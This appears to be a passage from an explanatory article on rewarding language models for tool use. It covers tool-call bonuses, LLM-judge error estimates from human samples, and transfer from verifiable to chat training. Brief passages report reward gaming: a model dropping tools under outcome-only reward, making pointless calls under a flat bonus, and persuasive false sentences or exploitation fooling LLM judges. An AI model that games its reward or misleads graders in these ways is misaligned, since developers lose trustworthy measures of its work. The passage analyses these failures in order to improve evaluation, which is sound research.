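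Rewarding only the outcome drove tool use to zero while the total reward kept rising. A call can fail, so a model that often succeeds without tools can do better by avoiding them. A flat bonus of 0.2 for every question kept the tools in use but led to more pointless operations, such as unnecessary rotations or showing the same image again. This agrees with the earlier finding that a flat bonus increases helpful and harmful calls alike. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

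| Benchmark | After imitation | Same bonus for all questions | Bonus according to measured need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small details (V*) | 77.0 | 77.0 | 85.9 |
| Large images (HRBench 8K) | 69.5 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Text in images (OCRBench) | 78.2 | 81.7 | 85.1 |
| Real scenes, in Chinese (MME-RealWorld-CN) | 54.4 | 50.6 | 68.7 |
| Scientific figures (ArxivQA-2k) | 66.9 | 69.1 | 74.5 |

The selective bonus was better on all nine benchmarks that Mao and colleagues tested. Some of the advantage may come from the bonus's size, since it was 0.5 instead of 0.2 on the questions with the clearest need.

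The measurement can give the highest bonus to a question on which tools don't help. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 16 attempts without tools. With tools available, it uses them every time and is right in 4 of 8. Its success rate is 50 per cent either way, but $g$ is 4 and $d$ is 0, so the question gets the highest bonus. Mao and colleagues expect a model that can answer directly to do so, because nothing has yet rewarded it for using tools, but that depends on its habits after imitation. Comparing the two success rates would remove the need for this assumption.

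The researchers also measured the value of individual steps when they built the examples for imitation. Eight models of different sizes tried to answer the question using the evidence available before a step, then again using the evidence available after it. If two models were right before a crop and six were right after it, the step's value would be 0.5. The researchers abandoned a path when a step made the models' answers worse or two steps in a row made no difference. This method shows which call helped, whereas the bonus in reinforcement learning credits the whole attempt.

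Both measurements require a reference answer. They also suit tools that only read or transform data, because the shop can't issue a refund 24 times to see whether it helps. In a restorable environment, the shop could at least test the lookups.

### Reading a sample

People can't read every attempt in training, but they can read enough to estimate how often a cheaper signal is wrong. Suppose an LLM judge passes 700 of 1,000 apology emails. The shop's staff read 100 passes and 100 failures, chosen at random, and find that 15 of the passes are bad and 10 of the failures are good. The estimated number of good emails is

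$$700 \times 0.85 + 300 \times 0.10 = 625$$

so the true success rate is about 62.5 per cent instead of 70. The staff need to read failures as well as passes, because otherwise they would miss the good emails that the judge rejected.

Small samples give rough estimates. With 15 bad emails among 100, the true share of bad passes could plausibly be from 9 to 23 per cent. Treating the PayPal study's 82.7 per cent agreement as a share of 50 conversations gives a range of about 70 to 91 per cent.

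Reading the errors can be more useful than counting them. If 12 of the 15 bad emails promise a voucher that doesn't exist, the shop can add a criterion against promising one. The shop would have to repeat the review during training, because the model's mistakes change.

Human labels are also uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three reviewing models with human graders on medical and science questions. The models' agreement with the graders was 79 to 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect, within the range earlier benchmarks report for agreement between people. A judge that matches one expert much more closely than that may be copying that expert's taste.

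### What each method takes on trust

| Method | What it can establish | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (MCP-Atlas) | The answer contains the listed facts | The list is right, complete and up to date, and the rest of the answer is true |
| Proxy state | The simulated records match the goal | A real system would have responded as the language model did |
| Rubric and judge | The judge credits the listed qualities | The rubric covers everything that matters, and the judge isn't being exploited |
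| Runs with and without a tool | Correct answers depend on the tool | The reference answer is right, and the model still needs the tool later in training |
| Human sample | How often the signal was wrong at the time of the review | The reviewers want what the user wants, and the sample still represents the model's behaviour |

The first three methods all rely on a language model's reading, so one persuasive but false sentence could pass all of them. None of the five can detect effects outside the test environment without outside evidence, such as the bank's record of the payment. The tied campaigns also remain a problem, because the expert who wrote the claims decided that the user wanted all three. For requests like that, preference pairs that reward asking a question may help more than a better way to score the answer.

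### Does training on testable tasks carry over?

Since refunds are easier to test than apologies, developers may train models mostly on refunds and neglect everything else. This would matter less if the skills learned from refunds transferred to other tasks.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer outside tool use. In each run, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the reward. The reward came from either a verifier that checks a final answer or a reward model trained on human preferences. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are tests of open-ended conversation, graded by a language model.

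| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

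Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, though far less than chat training did, so rewarding testable answers can also improve skills that the reward doesn't test. A model trained with 46 times as many verifiable prompts still scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so more testable data didn't close the gap. Chat training, which never used a reference answer, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

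Two features of the experiment could exaggerate these effects. The base model had not been trained to hold a conversation, so some of its first gains may come from simply learning to give a proper answer. The reward model and the LLM that graded the conversations may also favor the same traits in an answer. After adjusting for length and formatting, chat training still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8, so a preference for long, heavily formatted answers doesn't explain the gap.

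For tool use, the evidence is thinner. Davinci-Tool offers some support for transfer, because its large gain on MCP-Atlas came mainly from imitating trajectories that programs had checked. The MCP-Atlas tasks involve unfamiliar servers and written answers, but they still require definite facts, so the result is little evidence of transfer to apologies or reports with no agreed content.

Two results are evidence against transfer. ToolVision's model stopped using its tools when it was rewarded only for the final answer. Training on TOUMAII's pairs, in which the preferred response is always a tool call, made a model worse at recognising when no tool fits. In both cases the reward or the labels did not cover when to call a tool, and training made the model worse at judging this.

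Yin and colleagues' results with mixed training suggest that it helps to include some untestable tasks from the start. Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.9 to 46.5 without lowering the MATH500 score. When the reward model also scored the mathematics answers, AlpacaEval rose further, to 54.0, but MATH500 fell from 81.0 to 78.6.
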